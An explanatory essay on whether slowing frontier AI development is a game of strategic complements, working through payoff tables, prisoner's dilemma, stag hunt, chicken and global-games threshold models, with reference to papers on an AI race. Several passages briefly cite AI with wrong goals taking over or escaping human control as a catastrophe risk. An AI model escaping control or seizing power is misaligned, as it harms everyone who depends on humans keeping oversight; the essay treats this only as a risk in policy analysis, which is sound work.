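# Is slowing frontier AI development a game of strategic complements?

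## What it means for slowing down to be a strategic complement

Two parties' decisions are strategic complements when each party gains more from an action as the other does more of it, and strategic substitutes when each gains less. The terms come from economic research on firms that set prices or output in the same market. Slowing AI development is a strategic complement if slowing down is worth more to a developer when its rivals slow down too.

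Frontier AI developers are the few companies that build the most capable AI systems, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Governments are also involved, chiefly those of the United States and China. In September 2026, several heads of these companies called for a slower pace. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) then described one obstacle: a firm may be unwilling to hold back because it expects its competitors to carry on without it. The paper models two profit-maximising firms that each pick a speed between zero (a pause) and one (full speed). Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the US and China. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the players are states, and each chooses between racing and pausing.

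The simplest version has two actors and two actions. An actor either slows, which means holding back frontier development, or races, which means continuing at full speed. That leaves four possible outcomes, and one actor's payoffs from them go by four letters:

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actor slows | R | S |
| Actor races | T | P |

A payoff here covers everything the actor cares about, including profit, market position and the chance of a catastrophe. The rival also has four payoffs, which may differ from the actor's.

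### The cross effect

An actor's best response is the action that gives it the highest payoff, taking the rival's action as fixed. If the rival slows, slowing changes the actor's payoff by R − T. If the rival races, slowing changes it by S − P. Either of these gains can be negative. Slowing is a strategic complement when

R − T > S − P,

or, with everything on one side, when R + P − S − T > 0. The sum on the left is the cross effect: the amount by which the gain from slowing changes when the rival slows too. If it is negative, slowing is a strategic substitute. If it is zero, the rival's choice may still matter enormously to the actor's payoff, but it has no bearing on how much the actor gains by slowing. *Low-Rank Payoffs and Limit Uniqueness in Global Games* (2026) uses the same inequality, written for any number of ordered actions, to define a "supermodular" game, which is the mathematical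 name for a game with this property.

For a developer with R = 6, S = 1, T = 7 and P = 4, the gain from slowing is −1 if the rival slows and −3 if the rival races, so the cross effect is +2 and slowing is a complement. The developer still races in both cases because both gains are negative. Complementarity depends only on the difference between the gains, so a positive cross effect does not by itself show that anybody will slow.

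Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer (1983) introduced the terms "strategic complements" and "strategic substitutes" in *Multimarket Oligopoly*, a working paper that the *Journal of Political Economy* published in 1985. Firms' choices are complements if more aggressive play by one firm, such as a lower price or higher output, raises its competitors' marginal profitability (the extra profit from being slightly more aggressive themselves), and substitutes if it lowers that profitability. The three economists found that competition in prices and competition in quantities can each involve either, depending on demand. Knowing that AI developers compete hard therefore doesn't tell us whether their choices are complements or substitutes.

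Topkis defined supermodular games in 1979, and Vives brought them into industrial economics in the 1980s. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, showed that every such game has a highest and a lowest equilibrium, where an equilibrium is a set of actions in which each player's action is a best response to the others'. They also showed that players who learn by adapting to one another's past behaviour end up between those two equilibria. They acknowledge that these bounds can be too wide to be useful, because sometimes the highest and lowest possible actions are both equilibria. For AI, this would mean that everyone racing and everyone slowing are both stable.

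The sign of the cross effect matters for predicting whether developers will slow together. Suppose a developer puts probability q on its rival slowing. Its expected gain from slowing is (S − P) + q(R + P − S − T), so the cross effect, R + P − S − T, is the rate at which the gain changes as q rises. Where it is positive, credible evidence that one developer is slowing strengthens the other's reason to slow, which in turn strengthens the first one's. Fear that the rival will race can reinforce itself in the same way. Where the cross effect is negative, one developer's pause weakens the other's case for pausing, so a prediction that both will slow has to rest on something else, such as an enforceable agreement or a danger so great that each would stop alone. The sign also determines which theory can be used. In a global game, each player sees a slightly different private signal of some common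 state, such as how dangerous further development is. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, report that such games often have a unique equilibrium when the actions are complements.

### Speeds, stocks and more than two developers

Real developers choose among many speeds. A developer's payoff is u(a, b) when its own speed is a and its rival's is b. Speeds are complements when the payoff from going slightly faster rises with the rival's speed, which means the cross-partial derivative ∂²u/∂a∂b is positive. If the developer's best speed lies strictly between a pause and full speed, and its payoff curves downwards around that speed (∂²u/∂a² < 0), then its best response has slope −(∂²u/∂a∂b)/(∂²u/∂a²). A positive cross-partial makes this slope positive, so the developer goes faster when its rival does.

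The same condition applies to slowing. If we measure slowness instead of speed, with s = 1 − a for the developer and t = 1 − b for the rival, each reversal flips the sign of the cross-partial, so the two cancel and ∂²u/∂s∂t = ∂²u/∂a∂b. In the two-action table, the gain from racing is P − S against a racing rival and T − R against a slowing one, and the difference is again R + P − S − T. The arms-race intuition and the hope for mutual restraint therefore depend on the same condition, because a developer that has more to gain from racing when its rivals race also has more to gain from slowing when they slow.

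Reversing only one player's scale, however, turns any two-player game of substitutes into a game of complements, as Vives and Vravosinos (2024) explain in *Strategic complementarity in games*. Milgrom and Roberts do this in a model of two oil firms with neighbouring tracts, where early drilling by one makes it more profitable for the other to wait for the first well's results. The game is supermodular only if "higher" means more drilling for one firm and less for the other. For AI developers, that relabelling would make one side's slowing a complement to the other side's racing, which would not help bring about a joint slowdown. "Complement" here therefore always assumes that both scales run from racing to slowing. With three developers, reversing scales does not turn substitutes into complements, since at least two developers must share a direction.

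Whether a game has strategic complements can also depend on which quantity is treated as the strategy. In Milgrom and Roberts's one-period arms race, a country with x weapons facing a foe with y receives −C(x) + B(x − y), where C is the cost of arms and B the benefit of relative strength. The cross-partial is −B″(x − y), which is positive if B is concave, that is, if an extra weapon is worth more to a country that is behind than to one that is ahead. In their version with several periods, where arms accumulate, the game remains supermodular if the strategies are the stocks held in each period, but not if they are the amounts invested in each period. Similarly, in Fudenberg and Koh's model of AI development, a firm's capability is the total of its past speeds, so an argument that capability levels are complements doesn't automatically carry over to speeds.

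For n developers, let Δ(m) be one developer's gain from slowing when m of its n − 1 rivals slow. Slowing is a strategic complement for that developer if Δ(m) rises with m. This condition can hold for some developers and not others. Vives and Vravosinos cite a study of Belgian manufacturing by Amiti and colleagues, which found strong complementarities in pricing among large firms and none among small firms. A leading laboratory and a lagging one could differ in the same way.

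### Four things easily mistaken for complementarity

The first is wanting rivals to slow. Nearly every developer would like that, and it means that R > S and T > P, so a developer is better off if its rival slows, whether or not it slows itself. Complementarity requires the rival's slowdown to be worth more to a developer that is slowing than to one that is racing, which makes the cross effect, (R − S) − (T − P), positive. Suppose R = 5, S = 2, T = 9 and P = 4. The rival's slowdown is then worth 3 to a developer that slows and 5 to one that races, perhaps because the racing developer can capture most of the market. The developer wants its rival to slow in both cases, but the cross effect is −2. Milgrom and Roberts therefore treat benefiting from rivals' higher actions as an extra condition. When every player in a supermodular game meets it, the equilibrium with the highest actions is the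 best one for all of them.

A developer can also prefer a joint slowdown to a joint race without slowing being a strategic complement, because that preference depends only on R and P, while the cross effect also depends on S and T. A developer with R = 6, S = 3, T = 8 and P = 2 would much rather that both slow than that both race. But it gains 1 by slowing when its rival races and loses 2 by slowing when its rival slows, so the cross effect is −3. These payoffs could describe a developer frightened enough to hold back while its rival races, but tempted to race once the rival's restraint has reduced the danger. Slowing can also be a strategic complement for a developer that prefers the joint race. With R = 4, S = 1, T = 6 and P = 5, for example, the cross effect is +2.

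Conditional willingness, as in "we will slow if they do", implies a positive cross effect if it is a literal report of best responses (R > T and P > S), because the developer then gains by slowing when its rival slows and loses by slowing when its rival races. But the statement may mean only that the developer would sign a joint agreement, which again shows only that R > P. It may also describe a policy over time, under which the developer slows today because its rival slowed yesterday and because it expects retaliation if it defects. Participants in the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) conditioned their choices on the opponent's previous behaviour and on who was ahead, and a pattern like that does not reveal the sign of the cross effect within a single round. Complementarity does not imply conditional willingness either. Slowing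 is a strategic complement for the developer with payoffs 6, 1, 7 and 4, but that developer races whatever its rival does.

Finally, developers may slow at the same time because they all heard the same news. Suppose a developer gains θ from slowing if its rival races and θ − 1 if its rival slows, where θ rises with the perceived danger. The cross effect is −1, so slowing is a substitute. At θ = −2 both developers race. If an alarming incident raises θ to 3, both slow, and an observer who saw only the timing might conclude that each slowed because the other did. To distinguish complementarity from a shared reaction to news, researchers need an event that changes what a developer expects its rivals to do without changing its own view of the danger. Such events are rare. Vives and Vravosinos mention a study by Hertzberg and colleagues that used the expansion of a credit registry in Argentina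 as a natural experiment to identify complementarities among lenders.

### The strong form and the weak form

The discussion so far concerns the strong form of complementarity, in which the gain from slowing rises when rivals slow. Economists call this increasing differences. A weaker form, called single crossing, allows the gain to rise or fall as more rivals slow, as long as it changes sign at most once, from negative to positive. With two actors, this means that if slowing is at least as good as racing when the rival races, it is also at least as good when the rival slows, and the same holds for "strictly better". The strong form implies the weak form, but the weak form does not imply the strong one (*Abstract Interpretation of Supermodular Games*, 2015). For example, the developer with payoffs 5, 2, 9 and 4 satisfies only the weak form. Its gain from slowing falls from −2 when the rival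 races to −4 when the rival slows, so the strong form fails, but the weak form holds because the gain is negative in both cases.

For many purposes the weak form is enough. According to *Tarski's Theorem, Supermodular Games, and the Complexity of Equilibria* (2019), games that satisfy only the weaker conditions still have equilibria in which nobody randomises. The weak form also depends only on how a player ranks outcomes, while the strong form depends on the size of the payoffs and can appear or vanish when they are put on a different scale. Milgrom and Roberts show this with Reinganum's model of firms racing for a patent, which is supermodular only after the payoffs are replaced with their logarithms. Fudenberg and Koh's profit function behaves similarly. Leaving disaster aside, a firm with capability A facing a rival with capability B earns exp(αA − βB), with α and β positive. More capability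 always raises profit, so the weak form holds trivially. The strong form fails because the cross-partial, −αβ exp(αA − βB), is negative. Taking logarithms makes the cross-partial zero.

The weak form has two drawbacks for the question of slowing AI. One is that it may not hold after separate payoffs are added together, as Vives and Vravosinos note in a footnote. Suppose the earlier developer, with payoffs 5, 2, 9 and 4, receives 3 from a government for slowing, whatever its rival does. Its gains from slowing are now −1 against a slowing rival and +1 against a racing one. It therefore slows only if its rival races, as in the game of chicken, and the weak form no longer holds. The payment has no cross effect of its own, so the total cross effect stays at −2. Because cross effects add up, an analyst can work out the contributions of catastrophe risk, market share and government policy separately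 and then sum them, which single crossing doesn't allow.

The other drawback of the weak form appears when developers have to guess what their rivals will do. Suppose one of four developers has gains from slowing of −1, −4, 3 and 5 when none, one, two or three of its rivals slow. The gain changes sign once, from negative to positive, so the weak form holds. If this developer thinks it equally likely that none or two of its rivals will slow, its expected gain is 1 and it slows. If it becomes more optimistic and thinks it equally likely that one or two will slow, its expected gain drops to −0.5 and it races. Under the strong form, a shift of belief towards more rivals slowing never lowers the expected gain. With only the weak form, predicting what developers will do when they are unsure of one another requires a further assumption about their beliefs.

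## Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and chicken: what each implies

Arguments about slowing AI often depend on which game people take it to be. Defenders of racing usually describe a prisoner's dilemma, and advocates of restraint usually describe a stag hunt. Each game is defined by how it orders the four payoffs R, S, T and P. Some orderings determine whether slowing is a strategic complement, but others don't.

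The games differ mainly in the signs of R − T, the gain from slowing when the rival slows, and S − P, the gain from slowing when the rival races. Racing is dominant, the best response whatever the rival does, if both are negative, and slowing is dominant if both are positive. The numbers below are illustrative, and both actors have the same payoffs.

| Game | Both slow (R) | Slows alone (S) | Races alone (T) | Both race (P) | R − T | S − P | Cross effect |
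| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma A | 6 | 1 | 7 | 4 | −1 | −3 | +2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma B | 5 | 2 | 9 | 4 | −4 | −2 | −2 |
| Deadlock | 4 | 1 | 6 | 5 | −2 | −4 | +2 |
| Stag hunt | 6 | 1 | 5 | 3 | +1 | −2 | +3 |
| Chicken | 6 | 3 | 8 | 2 | −2 | +1 | −3 |
| Harmony | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 | +1 | +3 | −2 |

In a prisoner's dilemma (T > R > P > S), each of two laboratories would most like to race while the other slows, and would least like to slow alone. Both prefer a joint slowdown to a joint race, but the only equilibrium is that both race. Each laboratory would gain by breaking a promise to slow, so an agreement needs something that changes the payoffs, such as a penalty for racing.

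Deadlock also has T > R and P > S, but it has P > R. This would describe two developers who think the danger is slight and expect a fast rollout to enrich them both. They race, and neither wants an agreement to stop.

A stag hunt has R > T and P > S, with R > P. The name comes from a story of hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post, while any of them can leave to catch a hare. The AI version is a developer that would not run the risks of building a very powerful system if its rival held off, but would rather race than let the rival get there first. Both slowing and both racing are equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each expects of the other. If the rival slows with probability q, slowing is the better choice when

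q > (P − S) / (R + P − S − T).

With the payoffs in the table, a developer needs to be more than two-thirds sure of its rival.

Chicken takes its name from two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. Here T > R and S > P. A developer in this game thinks that racing alone is safe enough to be worth winning, but that racing together is so reckless that it would rather slow down and lose. In each pure-strategy equilibrium, one developer races and the other slows. In harmony, R > T and S > P, so each developer slows whatever the other does. Two developers who were certain that the next system would kill everyone would be playing harmony.

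In a stag hunt, a developer gains by visibly binding itself to slow down, but in chicken it gains by being the first to bind itself to racing.

### Which games settle the sign of the cross effect

The cross effect is (R − T) − (S − P). It is always positive in a stag hunt, where R > T and P > S, and always negative in chicken, where T > R and S > P. In both games, the order of the payoffs is enough to determine the sign.

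In a prisoner's dilemma both brackets are negative, and the sign depends on which is larger in size. The cross effect is positive when

P − S > T − R.

Slowing is a strategic complement if a developer loses more by holding back while its rival races than it forgoes by not exploiting a rival that holds back. In dilemma A the loss is 3 and the forgone gain is 1, while in dilemma B the loss is 2 and the forgone gain is 4. Both dilemmas rank the payoffs in the same order, so proving that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma does not show whether slowing is a complement. The same is true of harmony and deadlock.

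The developer races in both dilemma A and dilemma B, but the difference between them matters when something makes slowing more attractive. If slowing earns an extra 2 whatever the rival does, the gain from slowing in A becomes +1 if the rival slows and −1 if it races, which makes A a stag hunt. In the earlier example, a government payment turned B into chicken.

Rivals may also have different kinds of payoffs. If one developer has the payoffs of dilemma A and the other has those of the stag hunt, the first races, so the second races too. An observer might never learn that the second would have slowed if the first had. A developer with the payoffs of chicken would slow against the same racing rival.

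### How the game changes as danger rises

Suppose θ measures how dangerous further development looks to both actors, from 0 to 9. The panels below show an actor's gain from slowing on the vertical axis. In the upper panel, the gain is θ − 3 if the rival slows (marked o) and θ − 6 if the rival races (marked x), so the cross effect is +3 at every θ. The lower panel swaps the two gains, which makes the cross effect −3.

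```
Complements
+3 |                          o           x
+2 |                      o           x
+1 |                  o           x
 0 |--------------o-----------x------------
-1 |          o           x
-2 |      o           x
-3 |  o           x
      0           3           6           9   danger
      race always | stag hunt | slow always

Substitutes
+3 |                          x           o
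+2 |                      x           o
+1 |                  x           o
 0 |--------------x-----------o------------
-1 |          x           o
-2 |      x           o
-3 |  x           o
      0           3           6           9   danger
      race always |  chicken  | slow always
```

In both panels, racing is dominant at low danger and slowing is dominant at high danger. The game in between depends on which line crosses zero first. With complements, the gain from slowing turns positive at danger 3 if the rival slows, but only at 6 if the rival races, so the game between those levels is a stag hunt. With substitutes, the gain turns positive first against a racing rival, so the game in between is chicken.

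With strategic complements, a joint slowdown can hold from danger level 3 onwards if each developer trusts the other enough. The trust required falls as danger rises. At level 4, a developer must be more than two-thirds sure that its rival will slow, but at level 5 one-third is enough. The payoffs alone don't determine where in this range two developers would switch to slowing. With strategic substitutes, one developer can stop at level 3 while the other carries on, and both slow only once danger reaches level 6.

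In practice, the lines may not be straight or parallel. The cross effect can be positive at low danger and negative at higher danger, so a prisoner's dilemma like A could turn into chicken. θ is danger as the actors perceive it, so two governments with the same evidence but different estimates of AI's benefits and harms could be acting on the payoffs of different games.

### Racing as the dominant choice

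Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to give a decisive economic and military advantage. In a race with China, he wrote, "the free world's very survival will be at stake". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes this passage as the essence of a view it calls "AGI Racing". It defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as systems at least as good as the most competent humans in every kind of thinking.

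Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find four premises behind the case for racing to AGI: AGI is feasible soon; whoever controls it while competitors do not can dominate everyone else, which they call a decisive strategic advantage; a nation's security depends on who gets that advantage; and somebody else is already racing or probably will. Defenders add that early AGI would bring large benefits, that safety researchers need advanced systems to study, and that AI which improves AI could make progress very fast. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent all this as a prisoner's dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 2.

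*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI models on safety scenarios drawn from game theory, also classes capability races as prisoner's dilemmas. In one scenario, a defence minister negotiates limits on autonomous weapons with a rival state. Mutual limits would preserve rough parity, but accelerating while the rival keeps to the limits would bring a decisive advantage in the air, which the scenario ranks as the minister's best outcome. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* uses the label in its title. According to *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from a group at KU Leuven, critics of a moratorium on superintelligence rely on essentially this argument.

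Racing is dominant only if falling behind is worse than a joint race (P > S) and winning against a restrained rival is better than joint restraint (T > R). Aschenbrenner's warning about survival supports the first condition but supports the second much less, since a restrained China would not be about to dominate anyone. To argue that T > R, a defender of racing has to value victory for its own sake or want AGI's benefits sooner than a joint slowdown would deliver them.

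The fourth premise is also odd for a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is the best choice whatever the rival does, so the case for racing needs no premise about the rival's plans. In the view Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe, there is no urgent need to race if China has no plans to build AGI quickly. An actor whose reason to race disappears when the rival slows has the payoffs of a stag hunt.

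### How Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum get from a dilemma to a stag hunt

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise the payoffs in three steps:

| Stage of the argument | R | S | T | P | Cross effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The defenders' view | 3 | 0 | 4 | 2 | +1 |
| A joint race is more dangerous | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning brings less | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | +1 |
| Cooperation brings more | 5 | 0 | 3 | 1 | +3 |

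The cross effects follow from the two philosophers' payoff numbers, but they ask readers to consider only how the payoffs are ranked. In the first two rows, the ranking is a prisoner's dilemma, which does not determine the sign of the cross effect. In the last two rows, the ranking is enough to make slowing a strategic complement.

For the first revision, they list several ways a race could end in catastrophe, including takeover by AI with the wrong goals, misuse by whoever controls it, and a preventive war. Solving the technical problem of making AI do what its designers intend would remove only the first. Racing also leaves less time to solve that problem. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with the systems at each level of capability before more powerful ones replace them.

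This revision alone removes the complementarity. A lower P weakens the reason to race against a racing rival but does not change the reason to race against a slowing one, so the cross effect falls from +1 to 0. If P dropped below 0, the game in the second row would become chicken. The philosophers apply the extra danger only to the joint race, although some of it would also arise if one nation raced alone. Lowering T as well, to account for this, would strengthen their case.

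The next step does lower T, but for a different reason. The winner may not be able to dominate anyone, because a small lead may not be enough and rivals might steal the leading model or sabotage data centres. The paper puts AI companies' security at about level two or three on a five-level scale whose top level would stop a well-resourced state. A sudden burst of self-improving AI could produce a large lead, but would also make it more likely that no human stays in control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't regard any of these points as conclusive, and concede that better algorithms could let a leader pull far ahead. Their revision lowers T only until it equals R.

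Increasing R from 3 to 5 finally produces the stag hunt. The increase reflects the benefits of cooperation, such as shared safety research, agreed rules and verification. A defender of racing can object that this redefines "not racing" to include a working agreement with the rival, whereas a state deciding whether to slow before any agreement exists still faces something like R = 3. The philosophers themselves say that avoiding a race may be hard without international coordination.

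Their other main argument is that a nation that races convinces its rivals that they must race too, and so may create the threat it feared. This treats racing as a strategic complement for the rival, although they are more confident that racing changes the rival's perceived incentives than its actual ones. The argument has force only if the rival is not already committed to racing. In 2025 they judged that no race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems and researchers still moved between countries. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, still hold that China does not appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

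Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether to race if the rival is certain to race regardless, which leaves open whether P or S is higher. They note that human extinction might be much worse than a rival's dominance. In that case P would be lower than S and, with R = 5 and T = 3, the game would be harmony rather than a stag hunt.

### The race as a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the assumptions that motivate a race: superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and states are well-informed, rational actors that care above all about survival. From these they derive three dangers. Rivals might go to war to stop the project. The developer might lose control of the system, which would be stronger than any army and would probably have to improve very quickly to gain that advantage. The few people who controlled it could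 overthrow their own government. They conclude that a state would not build superintelligence if it believed its rival would not, so R > T. This makes the game a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt.

Robert Jervis's 1978 article *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* uses the stag hunt to model the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make its rival less secure. Two states that want only safety can end up in an arms race because neither can be sure that the other won't arm. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each would arm even if it were sure.

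The risk of war strengthens the complementarity in Katzke and Futerman's account. They think a rival might refrain from attacking if it believed it could win the race itself. A rival that isn't racing has no such hope, so the danger of attack lowers the payoff from racing alone (T) more than the payoff when both race (P), which raises the cross effect.

In their matrix, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, one side gets 2 and the other gets 0. In the usual reading, with the row player's payoff first, the lone racer gets 0 and the game is harmony. The matrix matches their text only if the column player's payoff comes first, so that the lone racer gets 2. The cross effect is +9 in both readings. In the second reading, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. This would support their view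 that verification of an agreement could be far from perfect.

Another example in the same paper requires much more confidence that the other side will hold back. The United States is about to complete a superintelligence that it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, an outcome it considers as bad as losing control of its own. A state that cares only about survival therefore builds. Let survival count as 1 and either disaster as 0. Then R = 1 and S = 0. Because the United States finishes first, building gives it 0.9 whatever China does, so T = P = 0.9. This is also a stag hunt, with a cross effect of +1, but the United States should hold back only if it is more than 90 per cent sure that China will.

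Katzke and Futerman say that the confidence required falls as the gap between joint restraint and joint racing widens. That is true if the other payoffs stay fixed, but the threshold depends on R − T and P − S. With R = 100, S = 1, T = 99 and P = 3, joint restraint is much better than a joint race, but a state still has to be two-thirds sure that its rival will hold back, just as in the stag hunt with payoffs 6, 1, 5 and 3.

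A critic could question the assumption that states want only survival. In the example above, where the chance of losing control is 10 per cent, suppose the United States valued a superintelligence under its control 12 per cent more than survival without one. Building would then give about 1.01, and racing would be dominant. At that level of risk, a modest preference for supremacy is enough to overturn the result. If the chance of losing control were 50 per cent, the United States would have to value a superintelligence under its control more than twice as much as survival without one.

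An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, makes the related objection that the United States and China are in a "suicide region", where both know the technology is unsafe but each fears the other's success more. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also uses the phrase in its subtitle. In its model, the first player to deploy AGI takes nearly the whole market if the system works as intended, but a failure is a global catastrophe. Waiting therefore doesn't protect a player from a rival's mistake.

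However, fear of the other side's success only establishes that P > S, which is also true in a stag hunt. It explains why two frightened states might keep racing, but not why they would race if each could see that the other had stopped. To explain that, the Lowy article relies on the size of the prize. It grants that nobody in a normal market would build a product with an even chance of exploding, but argues that the calculation changes when the winner might gain the world. It therefore disagrees with Katzke and Futerman about whether T exceeds R.

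### Chicken and brinkmanship

Glenn Snyder's 1971 article *"Prisoner's Dilemma" and "Chicken" Models in International Politics* compares the two games. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites both Snyder and Jervis. Writers on AI tend to use chicken to discuss confrontation. *GT-HarmBench* uses it for brinkmanship, in which each side risks disaster to make the other back down, and reserves the prisoner's dilemma for capability races.

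Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research. But they think either might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. Such brinkmanship is a game of chicken if each side would rather back down than fight, but would rather stand firm if the other is going to back down. The race that led to the crisis may still have been a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt.

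The choice of speed is itself a game of chicken only if an actor prefers losing the race to running in it (S > P). Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton expressing such a preference about the fear that the first atomic test would set fire to the atmosphere. He thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. They call his position extreme, and their own argument does not depend on it.

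Chicken also requires T > R, so the same actor must find racing alone worth the risk. Both conditions can hold if most of the danger comes from competition, for instance because two rivals skip safety tests to keep up with each other and a lone racer would not. If the technology is very dangerous in any hands, racing alone isn't worth the risk either, and the game is harmony. A defender of racing can also dispute S > P directly, using an objection that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider. The objection is that if the rival is racing anyway, most of the danger exists whatever the actor does. Slowing then adds little safety and greatly raises the chance of domination by the rival, so P is above S.

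## Why a unique switching point normally requires complementarity

In the earlier diagram for strategic complements, the payoffs did not determine where between danger levels 3 and 6 two developers would switch from racing to slowing. A little private uncertainty about the danger can determine the switching point. Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, proved this for games with two players and two actions. Each player sees the true payoffs with a small error, and as the errors shrink, only one prediction remains. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner (2003), in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, extended the result to any number of players and actions, provided that the actions are strategic complements.

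### A worked example

Suppose that several developers each choose between slowing and racing, and that a developer's gain from slowing is

θ − c(1 − ℓ),

where θ is the danger of further development, ℓ is the share of the other developers that slow, and c is the cost of slowing alone. The cost falls as others join in, so slowing is a complement. Apart from the scale, this is Carlsson and van Damme's own example, in which two players decide whether to invest.

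Let c = 10. The gain from slowing is θ if everybody else slows and θ − 10 if nobody else does. Racing is dominant when θ is below 0, because development is then so attractive that a developer would race even if all its rivals slowed. Slowing is dominant when θ is above 10. If θ is between 0 and 10 and the developers all know it exactly, everyone slowing and everyone racing are both equilibria.

Now suppose that each developer has only its own estimate of θ, perhaps from internal tests. The estimate equals θ plus a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, independent of the other developers' errors. Before seeing their estimates, the developers consider every level of danger equally likely, so each developer's estimate is its best guess of θ.

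A developer with an estimate below 0 races and one with an estimate above 10 slows, whatever they think of their rivals. Every developer can work this out about the others, and that rules out further actions. Take a developer whose estimate is 0.5. There is a 36 per cent chance that any given rival has an estimate below 0 and will race. Even if all its other rivals slow, the developer can expect no more than 64 per cent of them to do so, which makes its expected gain from slowing at most 0.5 − 3.6 = −3.1. It races too. The same reasoning rules out slowing for all estimates up to about 1.5, and at the other end it rules out racing for all estimates down to about 8.5. Those limits are the starting point for another round:

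| Round | Developers race if their estimate is below | Developers slow if their estimate is above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 6.9 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| 6 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Limit | 5 | 5 |

When errors are smaller, each round rules out less, but the two limits still meet at 5. Developers' choices at a danger of 4 therefore depend on the possibility of a danger below 0 or above 10, even when their estimates are so accurate that none of them takes either seriously. Morris and Shin report that van Damme linked this "grain of doubt" effect to Thomas Schelling's analysis of surprise attacks.

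### Where the number 5 comes from

A quicker way to find the threshold is to suppose that every developer slows if its estimate is above some level θ* and races if it is below. A developer whose estimate is exactly θ* must then be indifferent between slowing and racing. Its rivals slow if their estimates are higher than its own, so it needs to know how its estimate ranks among all the estimates.

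A lab whose estimate is exactly θ* has no idea how many of its rivals will slow. Since it regarded every level of danger as equally likely, it can't tell from its estimate whether its own error was higher or lower than its rivals' errors. If it has three rivals, its estimate is equally likely to be the highest, second, third or lowest of the four, so the number of rivals that slow is equally likely to be none, one, two or three. With very many rivals, ℓ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The average of ℓ is one-half in either case, so the expected gain is θ* − 10 × ½, which is zero at θ* = 5. The same calculation answers the question left open by the earlier diagram, where the gain is θ − 3 against a slowing rival and θ − 6 against a racing one. The average of those two gains is zero at θ = 4.5.

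Morris and Shin call the uniform belief Laplacian, after Laplace, who proposed treating unknown events as equally likely. A developer with an estimate well above the threshold should expect most of its rivals to slow. But if it instead treats every value of ℓ as equally likely and picks the better action under that belief, it still chooses what the equilibrium requires. Developers therefore don't have to work through the rounds of elimination for the prediction to hold.

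The same method works when the loss from slowing doesn't fall steadily as more rivals slow. Suppose a developer that slows loses the full 10 if even one rival races. With n developers, a developer at the threshold puts only a 1/n chance on all its rivals slowing, so θ* = 10(1 − 1/n). The threshold is 5 with two developers, 7.5 with four and 9 with ten.

With two identical developers, the method selects the risk-dominant action, which lecture slides from MIT define as the best reply to a rival that is equally likely to slow or race. In the stag hunt with payoffs 6, 1, 5 and 3, a developer slows only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will too. Even odds fall short of that threshold, so racing is risk dominant. The theory therefore predicts that both developers will race, even though both would prefer a joint slowdown.

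Developers may not gain from announcing their estimates to each other before they act. Morris and Shin describe a result by Baliga and Morris that honest announcements can produce the better outcome if a player that does not cooperate gains nothing from the other's cooperation. But a developer that wants its rival to slow even when the developer itself intends to race has a reason to exaggerate the danger. Then no equilibrium with honest announcements achieves the better outcome, although partly informative announcements may still help.

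### What the result assumes

The argument has four main premises:

1. Slowing is a strategic complement. This is why each round needs to consider only one case. If slowing doesn't pay when rivals slow as often as they still might, it never pays.
2. The gain from slowing rises with danger. Otherwise a higher estimate would not be a stronger reason to slow. The premise could fail if the most dangerous systems were also the most lucrative.
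3. Racing is dominant at low levels of danger and slowing is dominant at high levels. The elimination needs a starting point at each end. If danger could never exceed 9 in the example, nobody would ever slow alone, and everyone racing would remain an equilibrium however alarming the estimates were. (Whether slowing alone is ever dominant for an AI developer depends on the model of catastrophe.)
4. Developers' private information is precise enough compared with what they all know in common.

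The fourth premise is easy to overlook because the developers in the example start with no common information. Suppose instead that published evidence gives them all the same rough estimate of the danger, with a standard deviation of 2. By Morris and Shin's formula, the threshold is guaranteed to be unique only if the private errors have a standard deviation of about 1.3 or less. If the public estimate has a standard deviation of 1 instead, that limit falls to about 0.34. If the private errors are larger than these limits, there can be several thresholds again, because developers with good public evidence are in something like the original situation, where they all knew the danger and could coordinate on either outcome.

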